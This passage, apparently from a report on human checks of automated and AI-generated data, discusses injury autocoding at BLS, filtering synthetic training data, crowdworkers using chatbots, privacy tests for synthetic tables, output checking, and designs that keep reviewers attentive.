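Another limitation is that the score estimates only the chance of a call-back, not the size of the error. Forteza and García-Uribe did not test how skipping the low-scoring interviews would affect estimates of Spanish wealth, and they call this a main drawback for anyone who wants to adopt the method. The bank was running a pilot when they published.

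### Coding workplace injuries

Statistical offices also have to sort written answers into categories, as the housing agency does with repair requests. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year. If a nurse strains her back catching a patient who has slipped, BLS assigns codes for her occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source and any secondary source. Before the 2014 survey, people assigned all of these codes.

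In *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, Measure (2017) compared human coders with a neural network on 1,000 cases from 2011. BLS hid the original codes and had three experts in different regions code each case independently, and national experts then settled any disagreements. Measure used the resulting codes as an answer key for both the original codes and those of the network, which was trained on 1.2 million other cases.

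| Code | Correct in manual process | Correct with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Overall, the network made an estimated 39 per cent fewer errors than the manual process. Nearly half of the event codes from the manual process were wrong, even after automated consistency checks and reviews at state and national level.

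Not all of these errors were careless. The experts agreed with each other only 70.4 per cent of the time on average, and some descriptions, such as "firefighter/paramedic", fit two codes. Many of the errors in event codes were only in the later digits. When Measure compared just the first two digits, the manual process was right in 82.1 per cent of cases and the network in 86.7 per cent.

The network did better than people even though it had learned from their codes. One likely reason is that individual coders' slips partly cancel out over a million examples. A mistake that most coders make would not cancel out, so the network's better performance does not address the concern about blind spots in the Spanish survey.

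The model estimates a probability for each possible code. BLS automatically accepts the most likely code if its probability is above a threshold, and people still code the rest. In the slides *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure explains how to choose that threshold. For each possible threshold, BLS combines the model's codes above it with human codes below it, compares the result with the experts' key, and looks for the threshold that gives the best overall quality. A case then goes to a person only where people tend to do better than the model, which is a stricter standard than sending people every doubtful case. This works because the model's probabilities roughly match how often it is right.

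According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the model assigned 26 per cent of occupation codes in 2014, about 85 per cent of all codes in 2019 and about 92 per cent in 2021 and 2022. In the 2020 survey, BLS had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the disease was new. The slides also recommend holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the model, which would reveal errors that can't be detected from its confidence scores.

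The share of codes assigned by people can also rise again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new classification of injuries for the 2023 survey. Its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) reports that the automated share fell from 95 to 72 per cent for the nature of the injury, while it rose from 83 to 89 per cent for occupation, which has a separate classification. An organisation that dismisses its coders once the model performs well may need them again when the categories change.

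Other systems only make suggestions. An inventory from the Department of Labor (2025) lists a tool that reads job titles and recommends up to two occupation codes to human coders, along with their probabilities. This is pre-annotation, and it may draw coders towards the suggested codes, as GPT-4's labels drew the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021), from BLS, sets out a plan to test whether people "uncritically accept" suggested codes, and whether it helps to show a suggestion only after the coder has chosen a code. BLS planned to use online workers because it had too few trained coders to spare.

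Johnson and Williams report in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics* that Canada's 2021 census used language processing to code almost 7 million written answers that the standard look-up system could not handle. People would previously have resolved these by hand, and the change saved about $4 million and several weeks.

### Errors that a score for totals misses

Selective editing works best when an office knows which total it needs to keep accurate and can estimate how much each record might change that total. Reviewers also need a way to find the correct value. Trade analysts know their products and can phone the company that filed a record, and the Spanish interviewers can call a household back.

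Even with good reviewers, the score fails when many small errors are in the same direction. In the earlier example, suppose 100 firms like firm C each report 39 too much. Each scores about 0.1, far below the threshold, so nobody reviews them. Together they raise the total by 78,000, or nearly 10 per cent of the standardising factor. The office might notice the jump but could easily mistake it for growth.

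When different people fill in forms, some of their mistakes cancel out. An AI system that reads every form may make the same mistake on all of them, such as including tax in every sales figure, so this weakness could matter more as offices automate.

In *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, the Census Bureau warns that a planned change to coding procedures affected the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. The change put an unexpected number of 2024 responses into one catch-all group of office workers instead of spreading them across several occupations. Scoring individual records would hardly have helped, since each response was a tiny part of the total. The Bureau traced the problem by comparing the written answers from 2023 and 2024. Reviewers could find this kind of error before publication by checking a random sample of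 records without seeing the assigned codes.

The score also doesn't measure harm to individuals. If the housing agency has 2,000 urgent requests in a quarter and the AI marks one from a flat without heating as routine, the count of urgent repairs is off by 0.05 per cent. A statistician can reasonably ignore that error, but it leaves a tenant without heating. A wrong injury code does less harm at BLS because BLS uses the codes to produce statistics. McKenzie and colleagues advise against selective editing for surveys that need clean data on every unit, and the same reasoning applies to any record an organisation uses to decide how to treat someone.

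An office can make exceptions for records that matter for other reasons. Garcia and colleagues wanted every diamond shipment reviewed thoroughly, whatever its value, because of rules meant to stop the trade in diamonds that fund violent conflict. The housing agency could use selective editing for its quarterly totals and still have a person read every request that mentions heating.

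## Studies of human checks on synthetic data

A reviewer of synthetic data often has no true value to check a record against, because a model may have invented the subject of the record, such as a tenant requesting a repair. Trade analysts, by comparison, can phone a company about a doubtful figure. The reviewer's checks should depend on how the organisation will use the data. Examples generated to train or test a model need to be correct and varied. Artificial records that replace confidential ones must not expose real people and should lead researchers to the same conclusions as the originals.

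### How errors build up in generated training data

Suppose the housing agency has a large language model write thousands of repair requests and label each one "urgent" or "routine", then trains a smaller, cheaper model on them. The small model learns the large one's mistakes and adds some of its own. If the agency trains a third model on the small model's output, the third learns both sets of mistakes.

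Rare cases can also disappear. If one request in 1,000 mentions a carbon monoxide alarm, a set of 1,000 generated requests has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A model trained on such a set would have no example to learn from, and a reviewer reading the requests one by one would find nothing wrong.

Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of decline, known as "model collapse", in *Nature* in 2024. The usual advice at the time was to keep generated data out of training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that developers could use such data safely if a verifier first discarded enough of the bad examples.

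### How good the verifier has to be

The verifier in Feng and colleagues' theory keeps or discards each example but never corrects it. In the terms used for the housing agency's clerk, it keeps a right label with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − h. For a simple task with two possible labels and unlimited data, they prove that the trained model will be perfectly accurate if

(1 − p) × (1 − f) > p × (1 − h).

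The right labels that survive the check must outnumber the wrong ones, or the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. The two numbers are equal when the error rate p equals (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − h)], which Feng and colleagues call the breakdown point. Without any filtering, it is 50 per cent. For a clerk who catches 60 per cent of wrong labels (h = 0.60) and rejects 3 per cent of right ones (f = 0.03), it is about 71 per cent.

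This condition is much easier to meet than the one for correcting a published table, because a clerk who wrongly rejects a training example loses that example but adds no error. When 2 per cent of 1,000 table entries were wrong, the clerk's corrections nearly doubled the number of errors. If she instead discards doubtful examples from 1,000 training examples with the same error rate, she keeps about 951 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and the error rate falls from 2 to 0.8 per cent.

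The theory also assumes that the verifier treats each example independently, but real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose 50 of the generated requests report having no hot water, and the model has wrongly labelled 40 of them "routine". If the clerk makes the same misjudgement and discards only 5 of those 40, the full set may still be mostly right, but 35 of the remaining hot-water examples will be wrong and at most 10 will be right. The new model will probably learn to label such requests "routine" too, which would leave those tenants waiting.

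### Tests with arithmetic and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical task, predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices, because software can calculate the right answers. They trained a model on 200,000 examples and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the truth. The model got 20 per cent right. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was correct 60 per cent of the time, but the one it ranked most likely was correct only 19 per cent of the time.

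They then used this model's answers to train new ones. Even with 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, the new model did worse than the one that had generated its data. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. Imperfect verifiers kept every right answer and a set share of the wrong ones. These verifiers began to produce a better model than the original at a breakdown point of about 65 per cent, which corresponds to catching a little under half of the wrong answers.

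Under the theory, the verifier would have needed to be stricter, because about 80 per cent of the original model's answers were wrong. But many of these were near misses (67 per cent of all answers were within 2 per cent of the truth), and training on a near miss presumably does less harm than training on the opposite label.

The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The researchers trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of them, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on a selection of its summaries. They scored a summary's quality by how many words it shared with the professional one.

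Selecting the generated summaries closest to the professional versions worked best. Training on only the top eighth gave better results than training on every professional summary in the collection. An organisation couldn't normally do this, since it would need the professional summaries that the generated ones were meant to replace. Among the more practical methods, using Llama-3 to select Llama-2's summaries was about as good as selecting at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. Being good at a task therefore doesn't guarantee being good at checking someone else's attempts at it.

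Feng and colleagues assume that both people and machines find it easier to judge an example than to produce a good one. But all of their verifiers were programs, so their experiments provide little evidence about people. The assumption is also doubtful for some tasks, such as finding the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

People may be more useful as a source of new material. *Escaping Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that developers can avoid collapse by filtering generated data and adding outside data, even if only a small share of the outside data is good, so long as that share doesn't shrink towards zero. People can supply outside data by, for example, rewriting a model's nearly correct answers.

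### What automatic filters add

Later studies have found that the benefit of automatic filters over no filter varies a lot. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), filtering the generated examples raised a model's score from 58.8 to 63.3 on one set of questions about images, but only from 72.2 to 73.0 on another. Training on only the lowest-rated examples gave 57.5 on the first set, so the filter's ratings reflected quality.

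Filtering can also reduce the amount of training data needed without improving the result. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) compared three ways of selecting examples: a language model acting as judge, a filter based on text similarity, and random selection. A model trained on 4,000 examples chosen by the judge performed about as well as one trained on the full dataset, which was more than twice as large. The similarity filter needed 8,000 examples to do almost as well. Both filters beat random selection, but neither beat the full dataset, which suggests that some of the rejected examples were still useful.

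In other cases, generated data are worth using only after filtering. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) reports that adding a full pool of synthetic data to real data made a large advertising system perform worse than using real data alone, while adding a filtered selection made it perform better. The filter selected examples by their effect on training, measured against real data, which a person couldn't determine by reading them.

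Repetition is another problem that is hard to see in a single example. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports so many near-duplicates in generated text that the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much as they needed. It also reports that selection methods developed for human-written data had different effects on synthetic data.

These comparisons don't show whether a human filter would do better than an automatic one, or whether the two would catch different errors. In the meantime, an organisation could reasonably have people label a random sample independently, so that it can estimate p, h and f for its automatic filter.

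### Crowdworkers who ask a chatbot

Organisations often hire crowdworkers to do this labelling. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 58 had used such studies to evaluate model output, 36 had used them to validate data, and 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from a language model. If a worker pastes the task into a chatbot, the organisation receives a machine check instead of the human check it paid for.

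Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how much of crowd workers' text is machine-made. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise medical abstracts and trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The program classed between 33 and 46 per cent of the 46 new summaries as machine-made, depending on the confidence threshold. It also classed as human all five summaries that keystroke records showed were typed without pasting, which gives the estimate some support.

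The follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found a similar rate of LLM use on Prolific, a platform designed for research. Two later studies found much less use there. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2025) relied on keystrokes to detect it. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI.

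| Data collected | Platform and task | People | Estimated share using a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk, summaries | 44 | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 168 | 33–35% |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific, three behavioural studies | 928 | about 9% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey about drones | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk, same survey | 49 | 84% |

The fall on Prolific may not be a trend. Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so people are more likely to cheat on it than on a short survey. The 928 participants had also faced measures to deter AI use, and the studies used different methods. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports possible signs of AI use, such as pasting, in 45 per cent of participants in another Prolific study, though some of them surely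 had innocent reasons. The contrast between platforms in Xu and Malkin's study is more convincing because both groups took the same survey, but Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has argued that the threat is smaller than people fear. His company's study of 5,200 participants on ten platforms flagged 1 per cent or fewer as AI agents on every type of platform except MTurk. Prolific has an obvious interest in this finding, and the study did not measure how many people paste in AI-generated answers, only how many participants were software completing the survey by itself.

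Ordinary quality checks can fail to catch these workers or even favour them. On Prolific in 2023, summaries classed as machine-made kept more of the abstracts' key terms than human ones did (40 per cent, against 31 per cent) and were much more alike. Speed is also an unreliable sign. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 cited unusually fast completion, but suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study typically took about ten minutes, against six for everyone else.

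Requests not to use AI and limits on copying help to some extent. In a second 2023 experiment with 720 workers, estimated use fell from 28 to 16 per cent when workers were directly asked not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29 per cent gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

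The greatest danger when workers check synthetic data is that they consult a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the model that generated the data. If a third of workers consult such a chatbot and three workers vote on each label, at least two of the three will have consulted it in about 26 per cent of votes. The chatbot will then decide the label, and the workers' agreement will look like independent confirmation. This is worse than the anchoring seen when annotators are shown suggested labels, because the organisation doesn't know that the workers have seen a suggestion.

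A multiple-choice label also has no writing style to analyse. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model label the same items, then measuring how much workers agree with each other beyond what the model's labels would explain. Workers who just copy the model should add little to that agreement.

### Why reading records cannot establish privacy

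Suppose the housing agency wants to let researchers study its tenants without giving them the real files. It trains a model on the files and uses it to generate a table of artificial tenants. An official could read every row, find no names or familiar cases, and approve a table that still reveals private information about a real tenant.

For example, one artificial tenant is a 29-year-old student in a new studio flat who owes £7,316.42 in rent. The agency has no such tenant, but a retired bus driver with four children owes exactly that amount. Anyone who knows his debt can tell that his file was in the data. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found this kind of leak in tests, where artificial records contained a value unique to one real person but otherwise differed greatly from that person's record. Conversely, a row identical to a real tenant's may be harmless if hundreds of tenants share the same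 few details.

Reviewers can't tell whether the table is useful by reading its rows either. Suppose that, of 1,000 real flats, 500 are old and 200 have damp, including 180 of the old ones.

| | Real flats | Artificial flats |
|---|---|---|
| Old flats | 500 | 500 |
| Flats with damp | 200 | 200 |
| Old flats with damp | 180 | 100 |
| Share of old flats with damp | 36% | 20% |
| Share of new flats with damp | 4% | 20% |

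Every artificial flat is plausible, and the totals for age and damp are correct. But in the real data, old flats are nine times as likely to have damp, and a researcher using the artificial data would conclude that damp is unrelated to age.

### Tests on the whole dataset

The simplest privacy test is to look for synthetic records that exactly match real ones. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that finding no matches does not prove that the data are private.

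A closeness test looks for near matches between artificial records and the real files used to train the model. In one version, described in *ReMIA* (2026), the agency would keep some real files out of training. For each file it did use, it would then check whether the nearest artificial record is closer than the nearest held-out file. If so for significantly more than half of the training files, the model has probably copied too much.

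Many companies and software libraries measure privacy by how close synthetic records are to real ones, according to *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). But *The DCR Delusion* found that such tests consistently missed leaks. In the example of the £7,316.42 debt, the differences in age, job and home outweigh the match on the debt, which is the one value that matters.

Researchers therefore also simulate attacks. In a membership inference attack, they try to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. Revealing this can be damaging in itself if, say, the data cover only tenants facing eviction. In an attribute inference attack, as *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) defines it, the attacker knows everything about a person except one attribute and tries to infer that attribute, for example by testing which possible value best fits the released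 data.

The results depend on which attacks the researchers try and whom they target. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) notes that typically only a small percentage of real records are vulnerable, so a low average risk can hide a few people at high risk. *ReMIA* tests the records least like any others as a worst case. *CoRTeC* (2026) runs four kinds of attack on 3,000 candidate records, half of them from the training data. As a control, it also treats 900 real training records as if they were synthetic. This works like a seeded error, because if an attack can't detect real records, its failure on synthetic ones is no evidence that they are safe.

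*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) shows how such a test can inform a public release. The researchers generated synthetic versions of wearable-device and survey data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. They then attacked eight records that were easy to link to individuals, using a looser privacy setting than the one they favoured, and concluded that the attack had failed. However, they judged whether a record had been in the original data by its distance to the closest synthetic record, the kind of measure that *The DCR Delusion* found unreliable. The limit built into differential privacy is probably a stronger reason than the failed attack to believe that the data protect privacy.

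Tests of usefulness compare the real and artificial tables. One common measure, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the shares in each category and halves the result. In the damp example, it is zero for age and damp separately but 0.16 for the two together, so comparing single columns would miss the problem. The most direct test is to run the analysis researchers plan to do on both tables and check whether the conclusions match.

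People still have to decide which analyses matter, which attributes are sensitive and how much risk is acceptable. Making these decisions is a better use of an official's time than reading rows of data.

### Checking results before they leave a secure facility

An organisation can also let approved researchers analyse the real records in a secure facility, often called a trusted research environment, where staff called output checkers review each table, chart or model before release. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) report in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* that this work requires training and that a shortage of staff has limited how far these facilities can grow.

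SACRO is a free set of tools that tests results as researchers produce them. A researcher adds the prefix "acro" to an ordinary command, and the software runs the analysis and checks the result. By default, a table cell fails if it covers fewer than ten people or organisations, or if the two largest contributors account for more than 90 per cent of its total. The software also blocks maximum and minimum values for subgroups, since these usually belong to one person, and checks that a regression has enough data. Each facility can change the thresholds.

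The software marks each result as "pass", "fail" or "review" and gives its reasons. The researcher can hide the failing cells or ask for an exception. The checker sees the result with the failing cells in red, along with any request, and decides whether to release it. She can overrule the software in either direction, because a pass means only that the result met minimum standards.

Exceptions need judgement because context can make a risky-looking number safe. A zero in a table of earnings may reveal that nobody in a small area earns above a certain amount, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without that organ reveals nothing. The software can require a reason for an exception, such as "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in Preen and colleagues' own demonstration, but it can't check whether the reason is good.

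SACRO does not yet compare one table with another. Suppose a researcher reports that 12 tenants in a building owe an average of £500, and a second table gives an average of £400 for the 11 who don't use a wheelchair. Both groups are large enough to pass. But the 12 owe £6,000 in total and the 11 owe £4,400, so the one wheelchair user owes £1,600. A checker who sees only the second table can't work this out. Preen and colleagues explain that facilities often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that the software assesses each result as the researcher creates it, without access to the others.

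Like selective editing, SACRO is meant to save skilled people's attention for the cases that need it. There is little evidence that it does so. Five British facilities gave detailed feedback and tested whether the software would run on their systems, and several organisations have since begun to deploy it. Automated tests cover more than 99 per cent of the main program's code, which helps show that it applies its rules correctly. Preen and colleagues report no figures for time saved or for the share of risky outputs that checkers catch with and without it. The red highlighting could help checkers find problems faster, or it could lead them to skim everything that isn't red. To find out, a facility could give checkers outputs with known problems, including pairs of tables that are safe to release separately but not together.

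## Trials of changes meant to keep reviewers attentive

Printing "Verify" beside each instruction did not help students in Skitka's study catch mistakes made by their automated aid. Changing the task itself sometimes works better. An organisation can hide the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own, make each check quicker, plant known errors in the queue, or send each reviewer fewer items.

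### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A clerk who has already marked a request "urgent" will notice if the AI then suggests "routine". Asking her to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step added to interrupt quick, habitual judgement during a decision. Hospitals use other such steps, including checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they answered first and could then change their answers,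 waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of participants who answered correctly when the AI was wrong. But people without any AI did much better than that on the same meals, so wrong suggestions misled many participants even in the forcing designs. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

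Accuracy across all meals was about the same with and without forcing, probably because participants in the forcing designs also used the AI's correct suggestions less often. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw its suggestion immediately. If those differences held elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy wherever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough inference from a small difference, but it matches the earlier arithmetic, in which false corrections matter more as errors become rarer.

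Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when its suggestions were wrong, so an organisation that lets staff choose their favourite review screen may get one that makes errors harder to catch. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, at least on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement.

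Reviewers who answer a question before seeing AI advice can still misjudge their final answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic or estimation questions on their own, then again after seeing a language model's advice. In some contexts, participants became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the advice.

The main drawback is the time required. A clerk who labels every request before seeing the AI's label does all the work the AI was supposed to save, which takes about 52 hours for 9,300 requests. Most organisations would have time to do this only for some items.

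### Typing figures twice

Double data entry applies the same principle to copied figures, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* defines it as two people independently entering the same form and a third settling any differences. Software finds the mismatches, so nobody has to find them by eye.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking (comparing the typed figures with the original sheets) or typing the data once. Each student entered 30 sheets. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing once. Two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of survey questions measures the same thing.

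This result should worry any organisation that asks a clerk to check a table against a PDF by eye. The factor of 30 won't carry over, because an AI system makes different mistakes from a student, but the clerk has to make the same visual comparison.

For *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, though it was slower than reading the data aloud by oneself. When participants using double entry made mistakes, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet, sometimes by adding a new error. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

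Two matching entries can also both be wrong. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports double entry at four research sites, where between 0.02 and 2.12 per cent of values contained errors. After a supervisor corrected them, the reported error rate at every site was zero. However, the procedure could find only errors that made the two entries differ, so it would miss a 7 that both typists misread as a 1.

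At the housing agency, the AI's extraction could serve as one of the two entries. A clerk would type the figures from the PDFs without seeing the AI's version, and software would list the differences. The AI's 310 would appear beside the clerk's 130, and a second person would open the PDF to check which is correct. If the PDF's layout led both the AI and the clerk to the wrong column, their entries would match and the software would miss the error.

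Organisations often don't need to enter all their data twice. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced errors in four trials of a drug for intestinal worms but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or the drug's measured efficacy. An agency could use a selective-editing score to choose which figures to enter twice, as long as it also included figures that matter for other reasons.

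### Making each check cheaper

Reviewers may skip a check because it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of checking against those of relying on the AI. Five experiments with 731 people solving mazes supported this view. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake.

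Anyone can check a suggested path through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but checking some of Beck and colleagues' emissions figures required specialist knowledge that a bonus could not supply. Software that shortens the check should help with items that can be checked as directly as the maze path.

Links to sources have some experimental support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Adding sources made them rely less on its wrong answers and more on its right ones. This is a better result than that of the forcing designs, which seem to have reduced reliance on right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

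At the housing agency, clicking on a figure could open the PDF at the cell it came from. The software should also show the column headings. If it highlights only the cell containing 310, the clerk will see that the two numbers match but may not notice that the column is last quarter's.

Highlighting the passages where the AI is uncertain has had less encouraging results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them a language model's answer to each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

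Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard. The shading reflected only how likely the model was to choose each word, and a model can assign high probability to wording that is factually wrong.

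Readers may also assume that somebody has checked the unhighlighted text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages, warns of this. It also notes that methods based on repeated answers show the least uncertainty when a model makes the same false claim every time. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted text would miss that claim.

Automatic tests can remove some of the reviewer's work. Before anyone reads the housing report, software can check that the office figures add up, that all forty offices are present, and that every reference appears in a library catalogue. A catalogue search would have flagged the invented books in Deloitte's welfare review. If software confirmed 450 of ENISA's 492 footnotes, a person could look up the other 42 in about an hour and a half, instead of 16 hours for the full list. But someone would still have to judge whether each source supported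 the sentence that cited it.

*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* shows how much electronic filters can concentrate errors. In a set of typed questionnaires, the filters flagged 416 ages, of which 11 were mistakes, while a random check of 800 ages found one. For the number of children, 12 of 223 flagged entries were mistakes, compared with 9 of 800 checked at random. A third filter, for age at marriage, produced many false alarms and no significant advantage. Even with the successful age filter, less than 3 per cent of the flagged entries were mistakes, so a person working through the list would still be looking for rare errors.

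### Planting known errors

Airport security software can add an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener is supposed to report it, and the software then tells her that the threat was not real. A data team can similarly plant errors in the data a reviewer checks and count how many she catches, without rechecking all of her work.

Suppose the housing agency plants 50 wrong figures among its 1,000 real ones and the clerk catches 30. Her estimated catch rate, h, is 60 per cent. With n seeds, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

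1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / n),

which here is about 14 percentage points. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many seeds, so one quarter's results can't show that a colleague who catches 35 of 50 is a better reviewer.

The agency can also estimate how many real errors she missed. If she found 12 at a catch rate of 60 per cent, there were probably about 20, so about 8 remain. At a catch rate of 74 per cent, about 4 would remain, and at 46 per cent, about 14. The true range is wider because the number she found also varies by chance.

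This estimate is accurate only if the seeds are as hard to find as the real errors. If all the seeds are misread digits, a clerk who catches 90 per cent of misread digits but only 30 per cent of last-quarter figures will appear to catch 90 per cent of all errors. The agency should therefore copy errors that its own system has made, in roughly the same proportions. It should also include figures it has confirmed as correct, to measure how often the clerk changes those.

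Seeding makes errors more common. Adding 50 seeds to 1,000 figures with 20 real errors raises the share of wrong figures from 2 to about 6.7 per cent. This might improve reviewers' attention somewhat, since people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the measured catch rate would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch in an unseeded queue. The agency could limit this problem by adding the seeds slowly, as Evans and colleagues did with their cancer cases.

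The agency must also make sure that it never publishes a seed. A safe arrangement has several parts:

- The seeds exist only in a copy of the data made for review, and the publishing software draws on the original.
- Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeds and their true values.
- Software removes every seed after review, whether or not the clerk caught it, and blocks publication unless 50 went in and 50 came out.
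- Nobody plants an error in a live repair request, because a false "routine" label could leave a tenant without heating. Copies of closed requests are safer.

A reviewer may rewrite the text around an error planted in a written draft, such as one of Draft One's absurd sentences. Software then can't simply restore the original, so the agency should use a separate practice draft.

### Sending fewer items to people

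An organisation can have people review only the items the AI is least confident about. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds. For example, software checking for duplicate repair requests could accept any pair that scores above 0.9, reject any below 0.1, and send the rest to a person. In the paper's simulations, sending more items to people brought little benefit beyond a certain point.

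How well this works depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patients' records. One audit checked whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test whether at least 76 per cent of the final answers would be right.

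| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share right after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Both ended up well above 76 per cent, partly because the researchers left a safety margin when they chose the thresholds.

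No clinician reviewed these cases, however, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would be right on 90 per cent of the cases they reviewed. If reviewers caught only a third of the wrong answers, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, a rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.4 would miss the target and that Sonnet 5 probably would too. The target is also low, allowing almost one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to people.

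Comparisons at a single target can also mislead. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Yet people had to review 61.9 per cent of cases with Qwen and only 33.9 per cent with MiniMax. The threshold has to fall between confidence values that a system outputs, and the nearest usable one for Qwen was much stricter than the target required.

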